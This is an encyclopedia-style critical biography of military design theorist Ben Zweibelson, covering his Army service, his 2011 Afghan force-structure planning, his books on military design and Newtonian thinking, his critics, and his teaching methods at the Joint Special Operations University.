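# Ben Zweibelson: from Army infantry officer to US Space Command design theorist

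## Who is Ben Zweibelson, and how did an infantry officer come to military design?

Ben Zweibelson is an American military theorist and retired US Army infantry officer. Since February 2022 he has directed the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, which is responsible for military operations in space. Before that he spent seven years running design courses at the Joint Special Operations University (JSOU) in Tampa, Florida. He has a doctorate from Lancaster University in Britain and has written several books. Nearly all of this work concerns "military design", a set of methods for questioning how a military organisation frames a problem and for creating new options before or alongside detailed planning.

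A US Army staff normally plans by the military decision-making process, a fixed sequence of steps from receiving a mission to issuing orders. Officers analyse the mission, draw up several courses of action, test each one in a wargame, compare the results and make a recommendation to the commander. The staff looks for a good way to do a task that someone higher up has set. Design starts earlier, with the question of whether it is the right task. Zweibelson gave an example in the reader comments under *Does Design Help or Hurt Military Planning* (2012), his two-part article for the online military magazine Small Wars Journal. A commander arrives in a region where few people can read and finds a literacy programme under way. Finding a cleverer way to run the programme is still solving the old problem. A commander doing design would ask why the organisation wants to change literacy levels, and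 might even decide to treat illiteracy as a strength. Zweibelson added that the Army would probably relieve such a commander before anything came of it.

The first formal method of military design was Systemic Operational Design (SOD), which the Israeli general Shimon Naveh developed in the Israel Defense Forces in the 1990s from systems thinking and complexity theory. Around 2010, the US Army added a simplified version, Army Design Methodology, to its doctrine. Zweibelson encountered military design around then, and Naveh's ideas made a much stronger impression on him than the Army's did.

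### Army service

Zweibelson first trained as an oil painter, and his first degree is in graphic design. He joined the National Guard to pay for his studies at the University of Connecticut, according to an interview summary by The Business of Government (2024), and then made a career in the infantry. The Business of Government's *Ben Zweibelson, PhD, Director, SIG, U.S. Space Command* (2024) lists his military qualifications and awards, including the Ranger Tab, the Combat and Expert Infantryman's Badges, parachutist, pathfinder and air assault badges, and four Bronze Star Medals from combat deployments. He has three master's degrees, which the Australian Army Research Centre's *Ben Zweibelson* page lists as liberal arts from Louisiana State University, operational art from the Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, and strategic studies from the School of Advanced Military Studies (SAMS)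 at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where the Army trains selected officers as campaign planners.

An author's note from March 2011 describes Zweibelson as a veteran of "OIF 1 and OIF 6", two numbered rotations of Operation Iraqi Freedom, who was due to leave for Afghanistan that June as a planner. In *Episode 19* of the podcast *Tipping Spears*, Becker counts four combat deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan, so one of them has no published date. The *Ben Zweibelson* page from Helion, one of his publishers, puts his combined service at 22 years. None of these biographies includes his units, his posts before 2011, a retirement date or a final rank. His last recorded rank is major, in the byline of Zweibelson, Martin and Paparone's *Frame Reflection* (2013). In May 2011 he mentioned that he had been in the military for over 17 years, so a total of 22 gives an estimated retirement date of around 2015,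 which is also roughly when the JSOU work began.

He turned to theory at SAMS, which he entered around 2010. By his own account, Naveh's influence there led him to read complexity theory, postmodern philosophy and critical theory. These were unusual subjects for an infantry major, and their influence shows in his later publications.

### The quarrel with the Army's manual

Zweibelson began attacking the Army's version of design while he was still a student at the school. He criticized the design chapter of FM 5-0, the Army's 2010 planning manual, in a six-part series in Small Wars Journal. In *To Design or Not to Design (Part Two)*, Zweibelson (2011) objected to the word "problem" in the Army's description of design as a matter of "solving the right problem". He wrote that most people in a tactical unit would define a problem as something one solves. The word already has a valid military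 meaning, with a short time horizon and a definite end. Officers who carry that meaning into design will start looking for the solution before they have understood the situation.

A month later, *To Design or Not to Design (Part Four)* (2011) made the more damaging criticism that the chapter contradicted itself. The first eleven of the chapter's fifteen pages described conflicts as open systems, which learn, adapt and resist mechanical handling. The Army then recommended dealing with such systems through lines of effort, which are chains of tasks that each lead to the next until they reach the desired end state. But if conflicts are open systems, an opponent will have adapted before the staff has completed half the tasks. Zweibelson attributed this contradiction to a military habit of treating every level of war as if it were tactics.

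In a 2011 passage quoted in Archinect's *design thinking and design theory as a system of logic*, Zweibelson wrote that the Army was trying to "salami slice" design into its traditional method, and suggested that it consider doing the reverse. He doubted that it would. In the author's note to Small Wars Journal's *Design Theory and the Military's Understanding of Our Complex World* (2011), he predicted that hardly any of these concepts would ever enter doctrine or become a step in a planning process, because thinking about design requires the military to let go of the habits it relies on for planning.

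Readers objected, and some of their objections were reasonable. Dave Lamy, commenting under the April article, argued that design was just mission analysis done properly. He said leaders had let staffs take shortcuts, and the Army had invented a new name for the existing standard instead of enforcing it. An engineer who signed himself Steve complained that the advocates mostly explained design by saying what it was not. He said he used linear and non-linear methods side by side every day and saw no reason to give up the linear ones.

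Zweibelson's answer to Steve was more moderate than the articles. He wrote that the decision-making process was not "the devil" and works when conditions suit it, but that the Army cannot tell when they do. In hundreds of after-action reviews, he could not recall anyone concluding that the staff had performed well and the doctrine had been wrong for the environment. In his recollection, reviewers always blamed the people. If that is typical, his argument is a good one, because an organisation that never blames its method cannot discover the method's limits. Fully answering Lamy, though, would require an example of a staff using design to reach a result that a careful mission analysis would not have reached.

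### The Afghan force plan

In the summer of 2011 Zweibelson was a planner at NATO Training Mission-Afghanistan (NTM-A), the command that built and trained the Afghan army and police. Senior leaders wanted a proposal for the size, capability and cost of a future Afghan force that would be sufficient against whatever threat existed in about five years. The force being built at the time was to reach 352,000 people. Zweibelson led the planning team, and he describes the work as "a design theory integration success" in two Small Wars Journal articles, which are the only detailed account of it. All the charts and worked examples in the articles are mock-ups for security reasons, so readers can follow the method but can't check the findings.

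The core team consisted of SAMS graduates, career strategists and other experienced staff. The wider group came from about half a dozen countries, and half its members were police officers. Zweibelson divided the work into five phases.

He called the first "de-tacticalization". The planners tried to ask why Afghanistan was as it was and why different futures might form, instead of "what" questions such as what the enemy's success rate or the literacy rate would be. Zweibelson drew a tornado on a whiteboard, an image adapted from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The flat ground stood for what the organisation already knew and had maps for, and the clouds for everything outside that knowledge. The storm's track was the past, the point where it touched the ground was the present, and nobody could say where it would go next. The image perplexed some planners at first.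 Zweibelson reports that it worked on a small group, but that readers of an earlier article had not found it much use.

In the second phase, "contextualization", the team debated and settled on four tensions that it thought would shape Afghan security: national sovereignty, the rule of law, the legal economy and the illicit economy. It then used quad charts, borrowed from scenario planning, a technique common in business. In a quad chart, two tensions form the axes of a square, and each quarter represents a different future. One chart plotted the threat to sovereignty, mainly the army's concern, against the threat to the rule of law, mainly a police concern. The other plotted the legal economy against the illicit one. Together, the charts gave sixteen combinations, which the planners could refer to in shorthand. For example, "Econ1/Threat3" meant a booming illicit economy and a faltering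 legal one, with a raised threat to law and order and a lower threat to the state itself.

The team chose five sample futures from these, most of them between the best and worst extremes. It noticed that the extremes were little help in choosing a force, because any valid force would do very well in the best corner, which the planners nicknamed "sunshine and rainbows", and no force would function in the worst, "hell in a hand basket".

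In the third phase, "problematization", the team built one Afghan force to suit each sample future. Specialists for the army, the police and the air force had each prepared a menu of packages, from small to large and from basic to advanced. In the mock example each service has sixteen options, which makes 16³, or 4,096, possible forces, too many to wargame. Building one force per future cut the number to five. The team looked for the minimum force that would be sufficient in each future, and the services had to fit together. For example, a mid-sized but sophisticated police force might need an army of a certain size behind it.

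The planners then ran the wargame, in the phase called "improvisation". They did not know which future was most likely, so they tested every force against all the futures, including those it had not been built for. They dropped one future as unfeasible, which left five forces and four futures, or twenty pairings. They began with the doctrinal format, in which the sides take turns and a referee decides, but soon gave it up.

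Its replacement drew partly on the biologist Thomas Seeley's research on bees. Seeley had offered a crowded colony five nest sites, one of them better than the rest. Each scout saw only one site, support built up for the best one, and the colony moved there without any bee having compared all five. Similarly, separate groups of planners worked through their own pairings without a commander in the room. A red team played the enemy, a green team the population, and a white team unforeseen shocks. The groups scored each result green, amber or red against agreed criteria and entered it in a decision matrix, and the whole team voted. Two forces ranked highest and one did badly.

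Zweibelson was most pleased with the result about the police. Many people at NTM-A had assumed that the future force would need a very large police element, as counterinsurgency doctrine suggested. The option with the large police force did worse than expected, and the planners concluded that quality and the balance between the services mattered more than size. In the second Small Wars Journal article, he called this a testament to the power of swarm theory to counter institutional bias. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because nobody ran the same forces through a conventional wargame for comparison. The groups also briefed one another on their results, and Zweibelson admitted in a footnote that bees do not do this. Small groups working separately, with clear criteria and a vote, could well have produced the same surprise without swarm theory.

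In the last phase, "final design", the planners presented their recommendation to senior leaders in an ordinary briefing. The leaders approved it, sent it up the chain of command and later asked the team to examine two more options. The team judged one unworkable because it rested on too many assumptions, and kept its original recommendation. Over the following months outsiders proposed dozens of alternatives, and none did as well, which Zweibelson took as a sign that the recommendation was robust. But each alternative was tested in the same wargame, under the same organising logic, that had produced the recommendation, so some of that robustness came from the test itself.

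The approval is also hard to treat as a success for design. Zweibelson shared the swarm idea only with selected individuals, simplified the vocabulary and left most of the conceptual work in what he called the "back room", because he feared the organisation would reject it. The generals therefore endorsed a force structure and a well-argued briefing, but cannot be said to have endorsed the method. Zweibelson was uneasy about keeping the method in the background and asked in print whether it was healthy for planners not to know the logic behind their own exercise. When a reader asked whether the team could have finished without its leaders' trust, he answered "Probably not" and wondered whether the team had just been lucky.

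### What became of the recommendation

The team's figure is classified, but a very similar one soon became public. On 22 March 2012 General John Allen, the commander in Afghanistan, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about a study that looked ahead to 2017 and tested several force structures against the most likely enemy scenarios. It produced a target force of about 230,000, which Allen stressed had the right balance of police and army. The horizon, the method and the finding about balance all match Zweibelson's account. Allen did not name the planners, so the link is an inference, though it would be surprising if these were two separate studies.

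Two months later the allies provisionally adopted the number. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NATO's Chicago summit, the Afghan forces would stay at 352,000 until the end of 2015 and then, if conditions allowed, shrink to 228,500 by the end of 2017, at an estimated $4.1 billion a year. This was a "preliminary model", open to adjustment. Two years later CNA (2014), a research organisation, was making a new assessment of the strength and structure the Afghan forces needed.

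Accounts differ on why the allies chose that number. Zweibelson wrote that senior officers had told the team not to let cost constrain the planning, and that the team based its plans on the threat and left budgets to higher levels. Officials told the Associated Press (2012) that economic reality had driven the cut more than new thinking about Afghan security. The larger force would have cost $7 billion a year. At the Senate hearing, the chairman, Carl Levin, cited a press report in which Lieutenant General Dan Bolger, the head of the training mission, had said the proposal was based on what donors would pay. These accounts may both be true, because a team looking for the smallest sufficient force will produce an answer that suits governments looking for a cheaper one, whatever its instructions about cost. In a footnote, Zweibelson quoted the Afghan defence minister, Abdul Rahim Wardak, who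 warned that nobody could predict the security situation in 2014 and that a cut not based on realities on the ground would be a catastrophe.

By Zweibelson's own standard, it is also questionable how much design took place. The team was imaginative about futures and forces, but nobody in his account asks whether a large army and police force, paid for by foreigners, was the right thing to build. That would be the equivalent of asking why one wants a literacy programme. He partly conceded this to another reader, writing that the planners had been tied from the start to many assumptions and "facts".

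A smaller job in the spring of 2012 came closer. NTM-A had to hand over more than a hundred training sites to the Afghans, and Zweibelson described the planning in Small Wars Journal's *Military Design in Practice* (2012). Four planners began by asking how the organisations involved saw themselves, and found that NTM-A was part of the problem. Its army and police directorates were each preparing their own transition plans, and neither could describe the other's. The team proposed a single plan, and the leadership approved the concept. Here the planners did change the question, from how to schedule the handovers to why the command could not co-ordinate them, though Lamy might still have called it good mission analysis.

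A year later Zweibelson was more pessimistic. He and his co-authors wrote in *Frame Reflection* that they had wanted to tell stories of designs that changed the game, but "could only find examples" of institutional pressure stopping such efforts. This seems at odds with the success he had announced in 2012. Most likely, he had come to see the force plan as good planning that didn't change the institution's view of the war.

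The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, but that does not settle whether the 2011 recommendation was sound. The Chicago plan made the smaller force conditional on improving security, and SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, found that the Afghans faced a larger threat than anticipated once coalition troops drew down. The collapse also does not show that a conventional staff would have proposed anything better, or that another mix of soldiers and police would have held.

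The collapse counts against any claim that the planning of those years gave Afghanistan a sufficient force. Even before it happened, SIGAR had found that the United States had designed a force that could not provide security nationwide. The collapse also draws attention to the corner of the chart where no force would function. The planners had seen that such a future was possible but could not know how likely it was. Their task was to choose between forces, so they concentrated on the futures in which the choice would matter.

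## What do the doctorate and the books argue, and what do critics say?

In *Beyond the Pale*, Zweibelson (2023) treats the fall of Kabul as part of a longer pattern. Since 1945, he writes, one conflict after another has frustrated the best-trained and best-equipped forces in the world. He thinks these failures start with beliefs about war that armies hold without noticing, before the bad policies or decisions that people usually blame. He has developed this explanation in a doctoral thesis, a long journal article and three books of theory.

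### The doctorate

Zweibelson was a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University in 2017, but Lancaster University awarded his doctorate, on 16 December 2020. His 468-page thesis is subtitled "Postmodern comedians of war". In *A military design movement*, Zweibelson (2021) asks whether the way American forces think and organise still suits this century's wars, and what design could offer where it doesn't. He traces how design spread through the English-speaking militaries and beyond, and how it changed to suit each country.

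He finds that the results do not fit the usual military categories of victory, achieved end state or failure. He describes a patchwork of experiments, local variations, resistance and some assimilation. In some cases, the institution destroyed the new idea to preserve its established beliefs. This is a history of how armies received design, not a test of whether design works.

An article Zweibelson published while working on the doctorate helps explain the comedians in the subtitle. In *Blending Postmodernism with Military Design Methodologies*, Zweibelson (2017) compares the subversive designer to a comedian, an activist or a theoretical physicist, all of whom upset an institution's norms without meaning to harm it. "Postmodern" refers mainly to a group of French philosophers who distrusted any single authoritative account of the world. He uses "modern" military to mean the large centralised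 hierarchy of the industrial age.

The thesis separates the claim that war itself has become postmodern from the claim that anyone can reinterpret war of any period in a postmodern way. People often confuse the two, but if war itself has changed, the old methods may have been right for the old wars. Zweibelson has leaned towards each view at different times. In 2017 he wrote that standardised planning had served armies well through the wars of the twentieth century. By 2023 he was arguing that some cherished military beliefs had been doubtful even when they were new.

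### The argument against Newtonian thinking

The argument begins with ontology, which concerns what exists, and epistemology, which concerns how people know about it. In *Lecture Series Unpacked*, Zweibelson (2025) introduces these terms by asking an audience to name the prettiest flower. People say roses or tulips, and they also know not to give red roses to a neighbour whose husband has just died. Bees visit flowers and weeds alike and follow none of these rules. The rules exist only in people's minds, though people treat them as facts about flowers.

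Armies have similar rules about war, and in Zweibelson's account they took many of them from physics. Military forces became professional over the same three centuries in which the natural sciences rose, and they copied the sciences' vocabulary and diagrams. He calls the result Newtonian thinking, which treats war as a machine with predictable causes and effects. A staff divides a situation into parts, treats it as fixed while planning, chooses an end state and works backwards to the actions that should produce it. *Beyond the Pale* reproduces a diagram from a 2011 joint planning manual in which a vague situation becomes orderly enough to plan for, then grows uncertain again once the plan is under way.

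Zweibelson doesn't think this is always a mistake. In the 2017 article he credits the same outlook with putting people on the moon and decoding the human genome. He argues that it fails in the open systems he describes in his criticism of FM 5-0, where the goal can change as well as the situation. In an interview with The Business of Government, he compared ordinary planning to finding a way through a maze by trial and error, whereas a nonlinear approach might be to dig underneath it.

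Zweibelson uses a model of three "loops" of thinking, adapted from organisational theory, to explain why armies seldom notice the limits of their method. The loops differ, for example, in how they treat the "centre of gravity", a term that Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, borrowed from mechanics for the point on which an enemy's strength depends. Planners still look for it. In single-loop thinking, a staff that picks the wrong centre of gravity repeats the analysis more carefully. In double-loop thinking, the staff asks whether this kind of analysis suits the enemy at hand. In triple-loop thinking, it also asks why the army assumes that an enemy has a centre of gravity at all.

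Zweibelson's alternative is the rhizome, a concept Deleuze and Guattari named after plants that spread by underground stems. A rhizome has no centre, so cutting one part does not destroy the rest. An insurgency might have no centre either, but a staff trained only to look for centres would still identify one.

Zweibelson thinks that armies are suspicious of designers who bring back unfamiliar ideas, and then resist, absorb or destroy those ideas. The title *Beyond the Pale* refers to the ditch and bank with which the English enclosed their settlements around Dublin in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Settlers distrusted any trader who returned from the other side with strange goods. The Israel Defense Forces dropped SOD after the 2006 Lebanon War, and the US Army absorbed it in simplified form. Zweibelson believed that announcing his team's philosophy in Kabul would probably have got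 them all fired. He wrote in 2017 that the team's products disappeared anyway after a few changes of personnel and policy.

### What each book adds

*Understanding the Military Design Movement* (2023) grew out of the thesis and is the historical book of the three. It covers the Israeli, American, Canadian and Australian forces, with separate accounts of the US Army and the Marine Corps, alongside the history of civilian design. In the accompanying lecture notes, Zweibelson starts with the Bauhaus, the German art and design school that Walter Gropius founded in 1919 after serving in the First World War. He concludes from it that defeated societies are open to radical ideas, while victorious ones tend to become more attached to their old ideas.

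*Beyond the Pale*, which the US Air Force's university press published the same year, is about planning. Half of it criticizes the methods of NATO and the American joint staffs, and the other half offers replacements, including rhizomes and planning for several futures at once. It ends with what Zweibelson calls an olive branch, a way to fit design into the existing planning cycle. He expects armies to take a generation or more to give up their most rigid concepts.

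*Reconceptualizing War* (2025) is Zweibelson's most ambitious book. New Books Network's *Ben Zweibelson, "Reconceptualizing War" (Helion, 2025)* presents it as the first to explain and compare all the paradigms of war, whereas each earlier theory had stayed within one. A paradigm here is a set of assumptions about what war is and how to study it. The scheme for classifying paradigms comes from the sociologists Gibson Burrell and Gareth Morgan, who in 1979 sorted theories of society by whether they treat social reality as independent of the people in it and whether they stress order or radical change. Zweibelson had already applied the scheme to armies in 2017.

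| | Order and stability | Radical change |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality is objective** | Functionalism: Western state warfare, Clausewitz, nuclear deterrence | Radical structuralism: Marxist revolution, Lenin, Mao |
| **People construct reality** | Interpretivism: war as shifting symbols and narratives | Radical humanism: activism that draws on critical theory |

The examples in the table follow a review that Zweibelson had the AI model Grok 4 generate from his manuscript. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-15 ~ How does Grok grok Reconceptualizing War* (2025) reprints the review. Zweibelson said he could spot no errors in it, though he disagreed with its criticism of the book's ethics. The book combines the four paradigms with the work of the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who distinguished three philosophies of war, which treat it as an instrument of policy, a struggle that carries history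 to its final goal, or a catastrophe.

The scheme helps explain why officers disliked his earlier work. Functionalism and radical humanism are diagonal opposites that share no assumptions. In 2017 Zweibelson associated postmodernism mostly with radical humanism, so he was offering armies the ideas furthest from their own. He seems less sympathetic to radical humanism in the 2025 book, where he calls some of what he places there "wokefare".

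A central difficulty is that Zweibelson wants strategists to combine paradigms he considers incompatible. If each paradigm has its own standard of success, it is unclear which standard shows that functionalism is failing. He usually cites lost wars as evidence, but that judges functionalism by a functionalist standard.

He has since written *Bad War Stories* (2025), a semi-fictional memoir of Iraq and Afghanistan, and *On Technology & War*, which extends his criticism of Newtonian thinking to new technology.

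### The complaint about language

The fullest attack on design came before Zweibelson had joined the debate. Milan Vego (2009), a professor of operations at the US Naval War College, wrote *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design* to stop the American forces from adopting Naveh's method. He called its vocabulary essentially unintelligible and thought the French philosophers behind it wrote obscurely to hide a lack of honest thought. That is more abuse than argument, but he also described a practical problem. In Lebanon in 2006, Israeli units received orders to "render the enemy incoherent", and many officers did not know what that meant. Vego argued that a headquarters with one vocabulary for design and another for planning will end up with confusion in combat.

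Zweibelson's books are difficult even for willing readers. The wargaming blogger at Rocky Mountain Navy, who normally finishes a book a week, was in his second week of *Reconceptualizing War* and expected to need a third. He was grateful for the Grok review because it gave him a framework for reading the rest of the book.

Zweibelson has several replies, some better than others. In the preface to *Beyond the Pale* he borrows one from the systems theorist Jamshid Gharajedaghi, who held that shared understanding comes at the end of a change and cannot be a condition for starting it. If everyone had to grasp an idea before anyone could try it, an organisation would never try anything unfamiliar, so doctrine should come last. This answers much of Vego's complaint, since a small group can work with difficult terms that have no place in an order to a battalion. By the same reasoning, the Israelis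 were wrong to put the new language into doctrine in April 2006, three months before a war.

Zweibelson's reply in the December 2025 lecture notes is weaker. When critics tell him that the average officer doesn't need words like "ontology", he asks how they know. When they start to explain, he tells them they are now using ontology. But this only shows that everybody has assumptions about reality. The critics were objecting to the word, and Zweibelson makes the point without it in his own example of flowers and bees.

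He also uses the terms "ontology" and "epistemology" loosely. His example of epistemology is an imagined argument between an Army officer and a Marine over whether centres of gravity exist at the tactical level of war or only above it. By his own definitions, a dispute about what exists where is ontological. He goes on to say that centres of gravity are only shared ideas, which is presumably why he calls the dispute epistemological, but the example could easily leave a student more confused about the two terms.

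The 2011 objection to the word "problem" gave Zweibelson a better defence, since a new word is justified where a familiar one would mislead. But he has to show this for each word, and one case doesn't justify the whole vocabulary of folds and assemblages. In practice, Zweibelson has often compromised on wording. Several journals rejected an article with "Postmodern Concepts" in its title, and one accepted it as "Three Design Concepts". In another article, he used the film *The Matrix* to make the philosopher Jean Baudrillard acceptable to military readers.

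### Lebanon and the question of evidence

Vego's other main criticism was that the method had failed in Israel and that there was no empirical evidence of its success elsewhere. Łukasz Przybyło of the War Studies University in Warsaw reached a similar verdict on Lebanon in *Systemic Operational Design* (2023), after studying Hebrew and English sources and interviewing senior Israeli commanders. He found that the IDF had no authoritative definition of SOD, although its institute had taught the method in six courses between 1996 and 2002. He concluded that an ambiguous and untested concept had contributed to the failure in Lebanon. He also noted that much of the English-language literature is more favorable to SOD than Israeli government documents are.

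It is still uncertain how much SOD contributed to Israel's failure in Lebanon. Both critics say the failure had other causes, and Vego lists reliance on air power and on effects-based operations, an American approach that involves planning a campaign around the effects wanted on the enemy's system. Some Americans argued that Israel's new leaders had already shelved SOD in early 2006 in favour of the effects-based approach. Vego answered by citing Naveh's own statement that SOD was the core of the new doctrine. Przybyło leaves the merits of design in general for a separate study. Lebanon is good evidence against turning an untested method into doctrine, but much weaker evidence against Zweibelson's version, which nobody used there.

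The IDF's response to the 2006 Lebanon war doesn't fit Zweibelson's history well. If defeat opens institutions to radical ideas, the IDF should have become keener on design, but it abandoned design instead. Zweibelson regards this as a purge, while Vego thinks the army learned from a mistake. Naveh was teaching there again by 2015, which supports Zweibelson's account a little.

Zweibelson conceded in a 2017 article that it is often difficult or impossible to show that design performed better, because a complex situation never repeats itself. This is true of wars, but it applies equally to his opponents' methods, since nobody can rerun Afghanistan to show that Newtonian planning was what went wrong. The article is also inconsistent on this point, because it calls the results in Kabul "highly successful".

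A less perfect test would give several staffs the same scenario, have only some of them use design, and ask judges who did not know which was which to compare the plans. Students at SAMS had tried SOD in a workshop with Naveh by 2005, so exercises of this kind are feasible. *Beyond the Pale* opens with a joke by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, who compared corporate planning to a rain dance because most advice improves the dancing but has no effect on the weather. Without such tests, it remains possible that design, too, improves the process of planning but not its results.

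Zweibelson's explanation of opposition has another problem. He writes that the officers least able to consider new theory have made the old theories part of their identity, which is surely true of some. But if rejection shows resistance and acceptance shows assimilation, no response from an army could count against his argument. The reception has also been milder than talk of heresy suggests. Besides the Air University Press book, the Army War College put one of his most openly postmodern articles on its 2015 summer reading list.

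### Whether the older theory was enough

Vego denied that traditional planning was ever as rigid as the designers claim. Properly understood, he wrote, it combines linear and nonlinear actions, takes politics, economics and religion into account, and reconsiders the objective and the centre of gravity when the situation changes drastically. Andrew Nocks, a retired lieutenant colonel who taught tactics at the Army's staff college, argued along the same lines in *The Mumbo-Jumbo of Design* (2010). In the comments under his article, he quoted older manuals, including a 2003 instruction for commanders to recognise when doctrine did not fit the situation and to depart from it. Nocks thought that if commanders failed to do so, design was treating a symptom.

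The three loops give Zweibelson a fair answer to Vego, because a planner who reconsiders the centre of gravity still assumes that one exists. His disagreement with Nocks is more evenly balanced, since both men saw officers who do not question their methods even where the manual tells them to. Nocks wanted better commanders, but Zweibelson thinks that training and promotion keep producing the same kind of commander. A comparison of staffs could help decide between them, but neither man offers one.

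Nocks also warned that design might end up like effects-based operations, which the services took up enthusiastically until General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, declared the concept a failure in 2008. Zweibelson uses the same episode to argue for design. He sees effects-based operations as Newtonian thinking at its purest and says their "ghost" still haunts American planning. Nocks proposed writing some of design's questions into the doctrine on command and leaving out the word "design". Zweibelson disliked that kind of absorption, yet he did much the same in Kabul a year later.

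The Newtonian label fits Clausewitz poorly. His idea of the centre of gravity comes from mechanics, but he also wrote at length about chance, friction and an enemy who reacts. Even his comparison of war to a duel, which Zweibelson uses to illustrate hidden assumptions, describes two people adapting to each other. Zweibelson's criticism applies better to the manuals, which kept the mechanical metaphor and turned it into a checklist.

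Both sides also borrow from science. Vego calls SOD pseudoscientific because it took its terms from systems theory, and Zweibelson suggests the same of doctrine that depicts war in layers like the Earth's crust, though he himself borrows from botany and bee research. A metaphor's origin doesn't settle whether it is useful to a planner, and the tests that could settle this are missing.

His replies are weakest on Vego's point about authority. Traditional planning starts from the end state because political leaders set it, and Vego complained that SOD included matters that belong to policy. An officer who asks whether the task is the right one may be giving the government good advice or taking over its job. Zweibelson says little about who should answer that question, though his theory covers at length how institutions silence it.

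Alice Paton, who reviewed *Beyond the Pale* for the Australian Army Research Centre in *Land Power Library*, found the book too cautious. She praised its research and its analysis of military tools, but was disappointed that it leaves the remedies mostly to commanders and strategic staffs. Soldiers at the tactical level know their surroundings best and can react fastest, and she wanted to know how they might use these ideas. She also asked how a state's army, which will always have a chain of command, could organise itself even partly as a rhizome. She concluded that Zweibelson's recommendations arguably stay within the pale. Going as far as she wanted would mean letting junior soldiers redefine the task as well, which would make Vego's question about authority even harder to answer.

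## What did Zweibelson teach at the Joint Special Operations University and for NATO?

Paton wanted design to reach soldiers well below the commander's staff, and it did at JSOU, the school of US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM), where sergeants could take the basic course alongside generals. General Joseph Votel, who led USSOCOM in 2015, backed design. He thought the standard planning processes had proved limited in long operations involving several government departments, and he introduced a "USSOCOM Design Way" for such cases.

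Zweibelson began as a consultant while JSOU was setting up its advanced design programme. In 2015 he was the main instructor for its class on design theory, and by 2016 he was course director. He was program director for design in 2017 and for design and innovation by 2019, when he was working as a contractor for Metis. The author's note in *Beyond the Pale* dates his full-time contract work from 2015 to 2022, so the "seven years" in his biographies include the time before he ran the courses. He moved to Space Command in February 2022.

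USSOCOM had decided in February 2015 to base the courses on joint doctrine, which, unlike the Army's, does not explicitly make design a part of planning. Zweibelson could therefore teach design as a separate activity, which he had wanted the Army to do since 2011.

### A week of design

JSOU's *SOF Design and Innovation Basic Course*, an undated listing that may be later than Zweibelson's time, describes a five-day, 40-hour course with three or four hours of preparation. It has 24 seats, mainly for staff who will serve on special operations design teams, and is open to civilian officials and students from partner countries. Instructors teach it at bases across the command and abroad. In *Beyond the Pale*, Zweibelson writes that he engaged with tens of thousands of military professionals in a decade of teaching and theorising. Ten thousand students would fill more than 400 such courses, so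 he must have met most of these people at lectures, conferences and similar events.

Students worked in teams. Instructors occasionally made a team wipe its whiteboards so that it would drop ideas that no longer helped and look at the situation afresh. The JSOU staff did the same with organisations in the command that brought them real problems. Some of the staff had unusual backgrounds for a military school. Nathan Schwagler, for example, also co-directed a creativity laboratory in the Salvador Dalí Museum in St. Petersburg, Florida, and was certified in a workshop method that uses Lego bricks, according to Federal News Network's *Military design thinking* (2019).

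The instructors' methods differed. In *Design & the U.S. Military*, Tracy Moss, a retired Air Force major and another design consultant to JSOU, describes a 2017 version with four activities: appreciate the context, imagine a desired future, identify challenges and opportunities, and develop an approach. Moss had deliberately removed the word "problem" from the model, which Zweibelson had also objected to in the Army's manual.

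Both of them used Ackoff's four ways of treating a problem. People can ignore it and hope it goes away (absolution), settle for a good enough remedy (resolution), look for the best available answer (solution), or redesign the system so that the problem no longer arises (dissolution). Moss made dissolution the goal. But Moss's "desired future" is hard to reconcile with the teaching of Zweibelson, who tried to stop teams from choosing one desired future and planning backwards from it.

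### Learning to notice a frame

In *The Multidisciplinary Design Movement*, Zweibelson retells a well-known story from Afghanistan. A military unit dug wells in villages where the women had to walk a long way for water, and was surprised to find the women sabotaging the wells because they valued the independence and time away that the walk gave them. The unit had assumed that a shorter walk was better. Designers call such a set of assumptions a frame. Zweibelson gives no unit, place or date, so the story is more useful as a teaching example than as evidence. A critic might also say the unit only needed to ask the women first, though it would have had to suspect there was something to ask about.

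In *Designing in Complex Security Contexts*, Zweibelson, Wetzel and Landis (2021) describe a JSOU classroom technique for teaching "frame awareness" through "Sharks, Dollar Signs, and Police Badges", which they present as one of the school's most popular. The article appeared in the design journal *She Ji*, so it was partly an introduction for civilians. They explain that military designers have taken ideas from postmodern philosophy and non-Western thought that mainstream commercial design doesn't use, and that civilians know little of this work, partly because much of it is classified. Secrecy also makes the teaching hard for outsiders to judge. The technique's popularity suggests that students and instructors liked it, but a better test would be whether students still noticed their frames once they were back at work.

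### The semiotic square

Zweibelson has described the semiotic square more fully than any other JSOU exercise, and it has its own chapter in *Beyond the Pale*. The Strategy Bridge's *War in a Box* credits the square to Greimas, a twentieth-century theorist of signs and meaning, who based it on Aristotle's theory of opposition. Greimas used it to analyse how terms get their meaning from their opposites. JSOU turned it into a quick way for large groups of beginners to imagine four different futures. Zweibelson calls this the "Z-method", presumably because the team fills in the corners of the square in the order one writes a Z.

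Suppose that a headquarters has orders to stop smugglers from carrying weapons across a border to insurgents. (This is an invented example. Zweibelson's own concerns a federal agency that fights the drug trade.)

The team starts with Future A, the one the organisation wants. In it, patrols, sensors and checkpoints seal the border, and no weapons get through. Facilitators ask for this future first because they know a team will choose one that lets it carry on much as it does now. Zweibelson compares it to a garage with enough room for everything the institution already owns.

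Future B is the opposite of Future A, so the checkpoints are empty and anyone may take weapons across. In Zweibelson's example, the agency's Future A is the end of the drug trade, and its Future B might be a country that legalises drugs, then regulates and taxes them. A team's first attempt at Future B is often superficial, but it is still useful to the facilitator because what the team regards as the opposite of success shows the limits of its frame.

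In Future C, the team combines parts of A and B however it likes. For example, licensed traders might cross freely at a few points while patrols guard the rest of the border. The facilitator then looks at what the team has kept from A. If every version of C still includes patrols, the headquarters may regard patrolling as part of its identity, whether or not the patrols catch anyone.

Future D cannot contain anything from A or B, which also rules out C. D is the difficult one because A and B usually share unstated assumptions. Here, both assume that the weapons come from across the border. In one possible D, the insurgents make their own weapons in local workshops, so sealing the border makes no difference and the headquarters has been watching the wrong place. Its staff might start looking for machine tools and the people who can use them, or ask why demand for weapons is so high.

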